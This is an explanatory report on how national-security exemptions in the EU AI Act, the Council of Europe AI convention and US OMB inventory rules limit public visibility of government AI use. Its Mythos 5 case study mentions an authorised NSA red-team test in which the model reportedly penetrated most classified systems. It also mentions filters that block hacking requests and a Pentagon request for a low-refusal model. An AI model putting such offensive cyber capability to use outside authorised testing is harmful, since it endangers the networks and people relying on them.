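# National-security exemptions in AI laws and their effect on public visibility

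## How AI rules inform the public, and how information is lost

Since 2020, governments in Europe and the United States have adopted rules that require AI developers to publish facts about their models and public agencies to list the AI they use. Most of these rules contain a national-security exemption, a provision that frees military, defence, intelligence or similar uses of AI from some or all of the duties. An exemption can reduce public visibility, which is what someone without a security clearance can learn about a model's existence, abilities, tests, uses and failures. It is hard to tell how much an exemption reduces visibility, because governments and companies can also withhold information in other ways. The issue has become more pressing as armies and intelligence agencies adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, from companies that also sell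 them to other customers.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released one new model in two forms, Fable 5 for general sale and Mythos 5 for vetted partners only. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with them, the two have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. Fable 5 has extra filters that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and block them or pass them to an older model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends US government networks, also had Mythos 5. Parts of the agency lost access later that month, after the Trump administration restricted the model's export, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

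The public can learn much more about the public product than about the national-security use. Anthropic has published a document of more than 300 pages on the public product. It reports, for example, that in a crop-disease exercise two of three teams of general biologists working with the model beat all three teams that included specialists, and that chemists caught the model making arithmetic errors. The company also names outside testers and keeps a list of its corrections, one of which changes a risk rating in the summary from "low" to "very low".

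Information about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from news stories, mostly with unnamed sources. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, relays a report that Anthropic's engineers were showing NSA officials how to use Mythos and build custom applications with it. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One, an official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was red-teaming, an authorised attempt to break into internal networks to find their weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also cites a US official who denies any outside breach. Warner's remark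 and the official's correction may be compatible, since an authorised team could have got into most of the systems. These accounts do not establish how many systems the model entered, how serious the flaws were, or which version of Mythos the testers used.

### The model, the use and the test

A citizen can still learn much of what the NSA's copy could do from the published report, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic states throughout the report whether it tested the version with the filters or the one without. The agency's secrecy hid how the model was used: which office gave it which task, with what data, under what limits and with what results. A model is normally used through an AI system, which is a working product built on one or more models. The custom applications that the engineers reportedly help to build would be such systems, and a report on the underlying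 model gives little information about them.

To learn from a test, a reader needs to know who ran it, on which version of the model and under what conditions. Some of Anthropic's biology tests used an earlier version with its harmlessness safeguards removed. The company expected that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to those of the final model, but did not compare the two directly. The results of the NSA's test describe both the abilities of Mythos and the security flaws in classified networks. The government has an obvious reason to hide the flaws, but a weaker reason to hide the abilities, because Anthropic had already described many of them publicly.

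All this depends on the agency and the public having the same model, and sometimes they do not. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a version altered for government customers and supplied only to them. Its users all work in classified environments, and a source in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) said these include top secret ones. The models refuse less often when they handle classified material. Anthropic wrote that they had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but the announcement contains no results. A test report on the commercial version is poor evidence about the government version, because safety tests are meant to measure this kind of change in what a model refuses.

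### Where public information comes from

Developers' own test reports are the richest source of information on models, and the law now requires some of them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report by the day they make a new model available to others. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card like Anthropic's meets the requirement if it contains this information. The statute requires little information about uses, only the intended ones and any general restrictions, so a developer can comply fully without naming any customers.

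Registers and inventories are the channels meant to describe how AI is used. The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but the Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. US federal agencies publish a yearly AI use case inventory, which omits national security systems (a legal category that covers intelligence, weapons and classified data). The exemptions therefore remove the most information from the channels through which citizens could learn who is using AI and for what.

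Incident reports could fill part of the gap, since a failure often reveals a use. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the California Legislature exempted these reports from public-records requests, and the public is to get yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027. Other monitors work from the press. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor, with a summary that an AI wrote. The summary names both Mythos and Fable 5 as having breached NSA systems, and presents the export ban as a consequence of the test. Defense One mentions only Mythos in connection with the test, and gives the administration's reason only as national-security concerns. The monitor's entry thus adds claims to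 the press accounts without adding a witness or a document. (The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that the entries do not represent its official views.)

Governments also evaluate models themselves. Britain does this through its AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's system card has separate sections for the institute's findings on the new model's hacking abilities and on its safeguards. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026, however, much American testing moved to a programme the public cannot follow. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in this programme and that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

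That leaves testing by people independent of both the developer and the government. Anyone with an account can probe Fable 5 and publish what they find, but they would need Anthropic's approval to test Mythos 5. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models for cyber work only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The split between public and restricted versions looks likely to last, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes one model in two forms. Outside review of a government variant such as Claude Gov is even harder, because a reviewer would first need access to a classified environment.

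### Classification and clearance

Classification is a formal government decision to restrict information to people with clearance. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an authorised US official marks information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage the official expects disclosure to do. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a certain level. The holder must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the particular information for work. Someone who discloses classified information can lose their job and, in serious cases, be prosecuted. Members of Congress can see classified material without a clearance because of their office, but they cannot simply hand out the documents behind a remark like Warner's.

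Officials classify information rather than products, so a model can be on sale to the public while an agency's use of it is top secret. Under the order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A developer can therefore ordinarily publish the results of tests it runs on its own model for its own purposes. If it runs the same tests for the NSA, the results can become secret.

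### Four ways information is lost

Some exemptions place an activity outside the law entirely. The California Legislature excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer assessing a model under the statute therefore does not have to consider what a federal agency might lawfully do with it, and may have nothing to publish on the subject. The public loses more this way than through secrecy, because the finding may not exist anywhere. A records request cannot help, since it covers only existing documents. Legislators and rule-makers can address this by narrowing the exemption or creating a separate duty for the exempt uses.

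Redaction is milder than exemption because the law still applies and a document still comes out, with parts blacked out. California lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and someone can contest the redaction.

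Contesting these exemptions is slow, and the result can be unclear. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The document was heavily redacted, but a legible clause showed that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. By Biddle's account, the lawsuit established that the Pentagon had asked for such a model, but whether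 it got one is still disputed.

The secrecy of classified information does not come from AI law. The flaws that Mythos found in classified networks are almost certainly classified, and they would stay so even if every AI statute lost its national-security exemption. The Freedom of Information Act does not help much either, because it exempts properly classified records and judges seldom overrule an agency on what those are. Someone with the authority can declassify the results or release a summary. Otherwise, people with access, such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, can provide oversight by examining the results in private, but the public learns only what those people are free to disclose.

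Information is also lost when officials or companies choose not to publish it, even though nothing forbids them to. In April 2026 Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to around 40 organisations and had named 12 of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who placed the NSA among the unnamed ones. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Yet the NSA's British counterparts have said that they have access to the same model, so the British government evidently did not think such a fact too dangerous to publish. Companies sometimes disclose American military customers too. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users. This kind of loss is the easiest to repair, because officials or companies can end it whenever they decide to talk. Customers, investors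 and legislators can press them to do so, and a new law could require it.

Silence and classification are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a refusal to comment is consistent with both. The NSA official who did not name the companies in the testing programme may have been protecting classified information, keeping a promise to the companies, or merely avoiding publicity. Any attempt to sort real cases into these two categories is therefore uncertain.

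### What the exemptions cause

One way to tell which of these losses the exemptions cause is to consider what would become public without them. If Congress required the NSA to list its AI uses publicly, the list would still omit Mythos if the agency's use of it was classified. If that use was not classified, the list would include it, and the exemption would have been what kept it from the public. Repeal would change much less for the organisations that Anthropic did not name, since no exemption stopped the company from naming them and California's statute does not require it to disclose customers' names.

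The exemptions are therefore not to blame for everything that governments and companies withhold in the name of national security. But the same exercise can also understate their harm. A duty to publish usually comes with a duty to test, or at least to write something down. An agency exempt from both may never produce the record that a cleared inspector could read now or a later government could declassify.

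## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national-security uses

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 to regulate AI systems according to the risks they pose. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop systems and sell them or put them into service, and on deployers, who use them in their work. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools that police use to profile suspects. Article 2(3) exempts providers and deployers from all these duties when a system is supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

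### The text of Article 2(3)

The provision, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* gives in full, contains three rules. The first preserves "the competences of the Member States concerning national security" (their legal powers to act), whichever body a state entrusts with the work. This rule adds little to the EU treaties, which already reserve national security to the states, but a government can cite it when a regulator asks for documents.

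The main exclusion covers AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act normally applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their systems, but a second exclusion covers systems that are not on the EU market or in service there and whose output is used only for those three purposes. A European army can therefore receive image analysis from software on American servers without bringing the American operator under the Act. Both exclusions refer only to AI systems, and the makers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties.

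The word "exclusively" applies to each sale or use, not to everything a product might do. If a company sells image-analysis software only to an army, neither has duties under the Act. If the company also offers the software to police forces, it must comply as a provider, but the army's own use stays exempt. This follows from the passage on mixed use in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties themselves. When the software is also sold to police, the company and the police might have to enter it in a section of the Act's register that is closed to the public, but the army would not have to enter its own use.

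The European Commission's public web page *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes. The law is broader, because Article 2(3) also exempts an army that uses an ordinary commercial system for a military purpose.

The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a contractor that runs surveillance software for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service. Because the exclusion depends on the purpose for which a system is used, it does not cover everything an army does. For example, a military hospital that uses a diagnostic system on civilian patients is probably using it for a civilian purpose.

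Under Recital 24, the Act also applies when someone uses an exempt system, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement or public-security purposes. The new user must ensure that the system complies. This could be difficult, because the original developer had no duty to write the technical documentation that the new user needs. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) asks what guarantees there are that a police force or prison would meet these obligations after taking over a military system. The recital offers none beyond the Act's ordinary enforcement, and a regulator can enforce the rules only after learning of the transfer.

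The number of systems that qualify for the exclusion depends partly on what companies choose to sell. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that building systems for national security alone will be profitable, because agencies depend on industry and industry usually starts with commercial products. Anthropic's Claude Gov models suggest that a large enough buyer can make a separate version worthwhile.

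### How national security entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which was chairing the national governments' negotiations in the Council, added national security to the exemption in a compromise text, on the grounds that the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of the member states. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, shows the two versions side by side and argues against the change. Seven other organisations endorsed the paper, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights.

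Their main objection was that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security, because developers build the same tool for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat. They cited Pegasus, the Israeli phone spyware, which its maker nominally reserved for national security but which governments allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law proposed exempting national-security use only "without prejudice to the application of Union law", so that an agency would have to justify each exemption as necessary and proportionate. It also asked whether face recognition on a peacekeeping mission would count as military. The final text does not settle this. It adds "defence" to the exempt purposes, but Recital 24 lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system back under the Act.

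The governments then widened the exemption in their joint position of December 2022, which covered private companies as well as public bodies and dropped the word "exclusively". Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's military-only wording. The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. The deal included national security and private companies, as the governments wanted, but restored "exclusively". The opening sentence of Recital 24 still lacks the word, probably because it was carried over from the governments' draft.

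It is less clear which governments pushed hardest. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* says French authorities played a key role in weakening the Act's safeguards, but that effort also concerned police powers, and it does not prove that France proposed this clause. Civil-society groups kept up their criticism after the deal. According to Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article, they fear that governments will invoke national security well outside its proper limits, for instance at the border.

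### The dispute over the EU treaties

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The legal dispute is about how much EU law that sentence displaces.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this in two judgments of October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telecom companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about calls and locations. Britain argued that this was a national-security matter outside EU law. The Court disagreed because an EU directive on electronic privacy already regulated the processing of customer data that the orders required of companies. It then ruled that the directive did not permit general and indiscriminate transfers to the agencies.

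In *La Quadrature du Net*, on French and Belgian laws that made companies store traffic and location data, the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by acting for national security. EU law applies if the state makes companies process the data. If a state's own agencies intercept communications without imposing duties on companies, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply, and the agencies are bound by national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court still allowed states to order general storage for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security, provided that a court or an independent body can review the order.

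Vogiatzoglou argues in the Verfassungsblog article that Article 2(3) conflicts with these judgments because it exempts companies as well as agencies. The Court's interpretation of a treaty ranks above an ordinary EU regulation. On this view, the exclusion cannot stand, at least where a private company takes part, as in most AI projects. In 2021 the member states proposed an almost identical exclusion for a new ePrivacy Regulation, which the EU never adopted. Vogiatzoglou sees that proposal as their response to the Court.

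The best reply is that both judgments concerned companies that an EU law already covered. The Court stopped governments from using national security to escape that law, but it did not tell the EU to write new laws for defence contractors. The preamble of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bases the Act on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection, and legislators need not use those powers in full. They also left out people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and nobody thinks a treaty obliged them to include those users.

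Constantino and van der Linden read *La Quadrature du Net* differently, concluding that the treaty did not require the EU to exempt national security. This weakens Recital 24, which cites Article 4(2) as a justification for the exclusion. The exclusion can still be defended, though, because the treaty may permit an exemption that it does not require.

The Court of Justice read the electronic-privacy directive's exclusion of state security narrowly, as covering only what the state does itself. Critics can argue for the same reading of the AI Act, but the Court would find it harder to adopt because the Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity". To bring contractors back under the Act, the Court would have to disregard those words. A challenge seems more likely to succeed on the meaning of "national security", which the Act does not define.

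In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Public security, on which the EU does legislate, concerns the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crime. The line is hard to draw in practice. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law describes public security in very similar terms, and that a developer putting a system on the market cannot know whether a future threat will be specific and grave or merely part of the general risk. Still, the definition gives a judge some basis for rejecting a government's claim that a matter concerns national security.

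Data-protection law also limits the exclusion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts national security too, but that exemption is subject to the Court's case law. If an intelligence service's AI system runs on personal data that an internet company collected, EU data-protection law may therefore apply to the processing even though the AI Act does not. People could then have rights over their data, and a regulator could investigate, but neither those rights nor an investigation would produce a public list of systems.

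Another defence of the exclusion is that national law already provides safeguards. Constantino and van der Linden cite the Netherlands, where the intelligence services act of 2017 requires accurate data, trustworthy algorithms and a human role. They compare these rules to the AI Act's articles on human oversight and accuracy, and accept that a democratic state with such a law may need no more. They do not think this holds for every member state, given the record of some intelligence services. The comparison is even less reassuring about public visibility, because neither of those AI Act articles requires anyone to publish anything.

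### Four cases

If a company develops a tool that ranks possible targets for air strikes and sells it only to armed forces, the Act covers neither the sale nor the use. This is the clearest case for the exclusion. International humanitarian law still governs the strikes, and Recital 24 calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. That law protects civilians but provides no public register, and Constantino and van der Linden object that it is enforced years after the event, if at all. The public learns about such tools from journalists and from governments that choose to disclose them.

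If an intelligence service lends its face-recognition system to police who want to identify a robbery suspect from security footage, the system comes under the Act, however short the loan, and the police must make sure it complies. The Act should also apply if the service keeps the system and runs the search for the police, because its definition of law enforcement includes work done "on their behalf". But this use would be hard to detect if the police receive only a name and the case file does not record where it came from, because neither the suspect nor a regulator would have any reason to ask about AI.

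A border tool is harder to classify. Suppose an interior ministry buys software to score travellers for risk and calls it a national-security system. The label alone does not exclude it from the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes several in migration, asylum and border control, and screening every traveller addresses a general and permanent risk, which the Court treats as a matter of public security. A tool for finding members of one terrorist cell would be more likely to qualify for the exclusion. A tool that does both does not serve national security exclusively, so the Act should apply to it. But the ministry itself first decides whether the exclusion applies, and a regulator who doubts that decision will have trouble getting the evidence. Until the Court rules, national authorities and the Commission have to enforce the limits of the exclusion,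 and Vogiatzoglou expects them to differ widely.

In the last case, an army borrows a hospital network's system for allocating ambulances and beds while the country is under attack. The system had a civilian purpose when its provider sold it, so the provider's duties continue and any public register entry stays up. The army's use is exempt, whether or not the army modifies the system. If the army were using it to help after a flood, the purpose would be civilian or humanitarian and the Act would apply. If the system sends wounded soldiers to the wrong hospitals during the attack, the duty to report serious incidents probably does not extend to the army's exempt use, and the civilian hospitals might never hear of the fault. When the hospitals get the system back, the Act's ordinary duties apply again, and if the army altered the system, the hospitals must check that it still complies.

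### The duties that fall away

None of the duties in the table apply to an exempt system. For other high-risk systems, most of the information goes to a national regulator, and only the register is public.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Who receives the information | Police, migration and border systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register the system and, for public authorities, its use | Anyone, through the EU database | The Commission and certain national regulators, with shorter entries |
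| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before a public body first uses it | The regulator, with a summary in the public database | The regulator, with no summary in the database |
| Report serious incidents | The regulator | The regulator |
| Give inspectors documents and access | The regulator, and equality or other rights bodies that ask it | The same |

Providers and deployers of ordinary high-risk systems do not have to do most of this yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments left Article 2(3) unchanged. They postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, and the main duties attached to them, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, border control and recruitment. The rights impact assessment is among the postponed duties. The articles on registration, incident reports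 and inspection took effect in August 2026 as planned, but they depend on the definition of a high-risk system, so on the natural reading they have no such systems to apply to until December 2027.

Systems already in use will have even longer to comply. A system on the market before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its maker significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Large EU databases for policing and migration have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030, according to the calendar in EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Statewatch calls this a total exemption until 2030, which is a slight overstatement because the Act's bans on certain practices apply to these databases in the meantime.

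As of December 2026, the exclusion is keeping few, if any, entries out of the register. It currently affects the parts of the Act that already apply, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) sets out in a timeline. The bans have applied since February 2025, and one of them forbids building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet. An intelligence service that does so for national security alone does not breach the Act. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in its paper that states could revive banned systems on national-security grounds. Since August 2026, people who publish deepfakes have also had to disclose that the material is artificial. A military deception campaign is exempt from that rule, so the exclusion directly hides this use of AI from the public.

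The exclusion will matter more after 2027, but it will keep fewer systems out of the EU's register than its breadth suggests. Registration applies mainly to uses on the Act's high-risk list, which does not include weapons or intelligence analysis. If legislators repealed only the exclusion in Article 2(3), the maker of a targeting tool would probably still not have to register it. An intelligence service's face-recognition system is different because biometric identification is on the list regardless of who uses it. To make military AI visible, the EU would have to remove the exclusion and add military uses to the list.

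### The closed register for police and border systems

The rules for police systems suggest that the public might learn little even if national-security systems had to be registered. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers and public users must enter high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure, non-public part of the EU database. Only the Commission and certain national regulators, usually data-protection authorities, have access. The recital on the database, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes this access as "strictly limited".

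The closed entries are also shorter. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the items that police and border systems leave out. The entries give the provider's name, the product and its purpose, but omit the description of what data the system uses and how it works, the certificate from any outside assessor, and the instructions for use. A police force enters its name and the system it has chosen, but no summary of its rights impact assessment. A regulator using the database can therefore see which tools a force has, but has to ask for the omitted information.

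Police lobbying helped bring this about. An internal document that Statewatch obtained credits a group of senior European police officers with "important changes" in the governments' position, including on the "mandatory publishing" of police AI systems. Lobbyists have reason to overstate their success, but the final text does give the police what the document describes.

A closed register is still much better than none. Regulators can count the systems, compare what police forces in different countries use, and ask for documents after a complaint. They could also publish totals without naming individual tools. Nobody can do this for exempt systems, because no one has to register them. If the EU ever covered national security, something like the closed section seems the most likely model, though governments might resist giving the Commission a list of their intelligence tools. Citizens would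 learn little from it directly, and the main benefit would be a record that a regulator had the right to inspect.

The public part of the register has also become less informative. Providers can avoid the high-risk duties for a system on the high-risk list if they conclude that it poses no significant risk and register that conclusion. Since July 2026, they have not had to include a summary of their reasons. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but the public can see only which of the Act's exceptions the provider relied on.

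### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges countries that join to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, including through transparency and oversight. Its exclusions are similar to those in the EU AI Act. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, and a country "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect national-security interests, on the understanding that the country respects international human-rights law and its own democratic institutions.

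The exclusion became broader during the negotiations. A December 2023 draft, which Constantino and van der Linden discuss, exempted only "essential" national-security interests. Negotiators dropped that word, which removed a possible argument that a routine use was not important enough to exempt.

The condition about human rights has no counterpart in Article 2(3), but it creates few new obligations. Vogiatzoglou notes in the Verfassungsblog article that the convention's explanatory report lists treaties that already bind the countries concerned, including the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Convention has no general exemption for national security. Someone who believes that an intelligence service unlawfully used AI against them can take the government to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. They would first need some reason to suspect such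 use, and neither convention requires a government to publish a list of the AI systems its intelligence services use.

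## National security systems and the US inventory of government AI

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Its nearest equivalent to the EU register is the yearly AI use case inventory, which the first Trump administration created in December 2020 and Congress wrote into law two years later. The inventory is more open than the EU register in that US police and border agencies have to publish their entries. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and so is AI in national security systems at any agency.

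### The legal definition

The definition of a national security system comes from the US Code's *44 U.S.C. § 3552* (2018). It covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation working for one, uses or operates, if the system meets at least one of six conditions:

- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic activities related to national security, such as breaking foreign codes.
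- It involves command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.
- Officials protect it at all times under procedures for classified information.

Congress made an exception for routine administrative and business systems, naming payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. The exception applies only to the condition about systems critical to missions. An army payroll system on an ordinary network is therefore not a national security system, however much the army depends on it. A payroll system that an intelligence agency runs on a classified network to pay undercover officers does qualify, because the exception does not apply to the condition about classified information.

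Only that last condition depends on secrecy, so a system can meet any of the others without holding classified information. For example, an intelligence office might use AI to sort public social-media posts. The definition therefore exempts some AI uses that classification would not have hidden.

The US definition is also broader than the EU's exclusion, which requires an exclusive purpose. A system meets the US definition if its use "involves" intelligence activities. Congress placed the definition among rules on information security, where breadth does little harm because it mostly means that more computers get stronger protection. That breadth is harder to justify in a rule about what the public may know.

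### The rules of 2024 and 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees executive branch spending and management, decides what agencies must put in the inventory. In 2024 it issued two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. A year later it replaced them with two new ones that kept much of the wording.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. Most agencies also had to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and identify those that could affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum excluded "AI when it is being used as a component of a National Security System".

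This exclusion had drawn objections when OMB published a draft. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) summarises and responds to 208 written comments. Some commenters feared that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national-security purpose, and so shield AI used in policing or immigration. Others asked how the rules would treat systems that serve both national-security and other purposes, or that civilian and intelligence agencies share.

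OMB kept the exclusion. President Biden had told it in Executive Order 14110 to leave national security systems to a separate memorandum, and Congress had already exempted the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon from the inventory. OMB added that agencies do not designate national security systems lightly, because federal law limits the grounds for doing so and each designated system must meet strict cybersecurity rules. This argument is reasonable for new systems, since few officials would take on those rules just to avoid an inventory entry. It is weaker for systems already designated, because an agency can add an AI model to one without a new designation. OMB did not answer the question about shared and mixed systems.

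In September 2024, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, or M-24-18, set rules for buying AI. It excluded all purchases by intelligence agencies and other agencies' purchases of AI for national security systems. Agencies had to share information about their purchases, but only within the executive branch.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025, and OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, now governs how agencies use AI. It repeats the exclusion in M-24-10 word for word, although OMB had cited the revoked order as its main reason for the exclusion. A footnote leaves the excluded systems to other policies, which now include the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*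 (2026).

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, governs AI purchases but excludes "AI acquired for use as a component of a National Security System." It also excludes everything that intelligence agencies buy. Even for the purchases it covers, it makes little information public. The government's central purchasing agency was to plan public guides for officials who buy AI, but the online repository where agencies can share contract clauses and negotiated prices is open only to the executive branch.

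Most of the information that reaches the public therefore comes from M-25-21, whose main publication duties vary by agency.

| What agencies must publish under M-25-21 | Civilian agencies | Defense Department | Intelligence agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan for complying with the memorandum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A strategy for adopting AI | Large agencies only | No | No |
| A yearly inventory of AI uses | Yes | No | No |
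| Summaries of waivers from the risk rules | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these duties covers AI in a national security system. The risk rules in the last row apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it and assess its likely effects, unless the chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. The Pentagon must publish a summary of each waiver as far as the law allows, so the summary could reveal a use that the department does not have to list.

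### What goes into the inventory

OMB issues detailed instructions each year. The latest, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), told agencies to list AI they were developing, testing or using, or had recently retired, whether they had built or bought it. It told them to leave out most research, and any AI that serves "either as a component of a National Security System or within the Intelligence Community". Agencies were to include a use when in doubt, "except for the exclusions set forth below". An official unsure whether a system counts as a national security system can easily read that exception as permission to leave it out.

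Agencies send their inventories to OMB and then publish a version on their websites. They may withhold an entry from the public on grounds such as those in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. They may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also required agencies to justify each withheld use. The 2025 instructions do not, and agencies only indicate on the form whether they want to withhold the entry.

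When the Justice Department withholds an AI use from the public inventory, OMB normally still receives the entry and can question the decision. Uses that the department decides belong to a national security system are less visible, because it does not have to report them to OMB at all.

Agencies also disclose little about the commercial AI that most of their staff are likely to use. OMB lists 20 common uses, including drafting documents, summarising reports, writing code and managing cybersecurity controls. An agency need only certify that it uses commercial AI for these, unless the use is high-impact. So a department could give its whole workforce a frontier model and disclose only that employees use AI to draft text and write code.

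The individual entries are more detailed, but they also provide little information about frontier models. The form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the model's name or version. For high-impact uses, agencies report whether they tested the AI before deployment but need not give the results.

FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* compares the 2024 questions with an early version of the 2025 guidance, which OMB had circulated inside the government but not published. OMB added the question about the vendor's name but dropped the one about the contract number, which researchers could have used to find the contract in public spending records. Agencies also no longer have to report whether a high-impact tool can act without human involvement, or whether it performs much worse for some demographic groups.

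### Excluding agencies and excluding systems

The exemptions for whole agencies come from the US Congress's *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which made the inventory a legal requirement. The Act exempts the Defense Department from the inventory and the intelligence community from all its provisions. The intelligence community has 18 members, many of them inside larger departments, such as the State Department's intelligence bureau and the FBI's intelligence branch. Because the exemption depends on who uses the AI, it covers even administrative tools, such as a chatbot that tells CIA employees how to get a parking permit.

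The exclusion for national security systems depends on the computer system rather than the agency. It can apply at any department, and to a contractor's system as well as the government's own. It is more precise than the exemptions for agencies because an ordinary personnel tool at a civilian department stays in the inventory. If Congress limited the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to this exclusion, they would have to list many of their administrative uses of AI.

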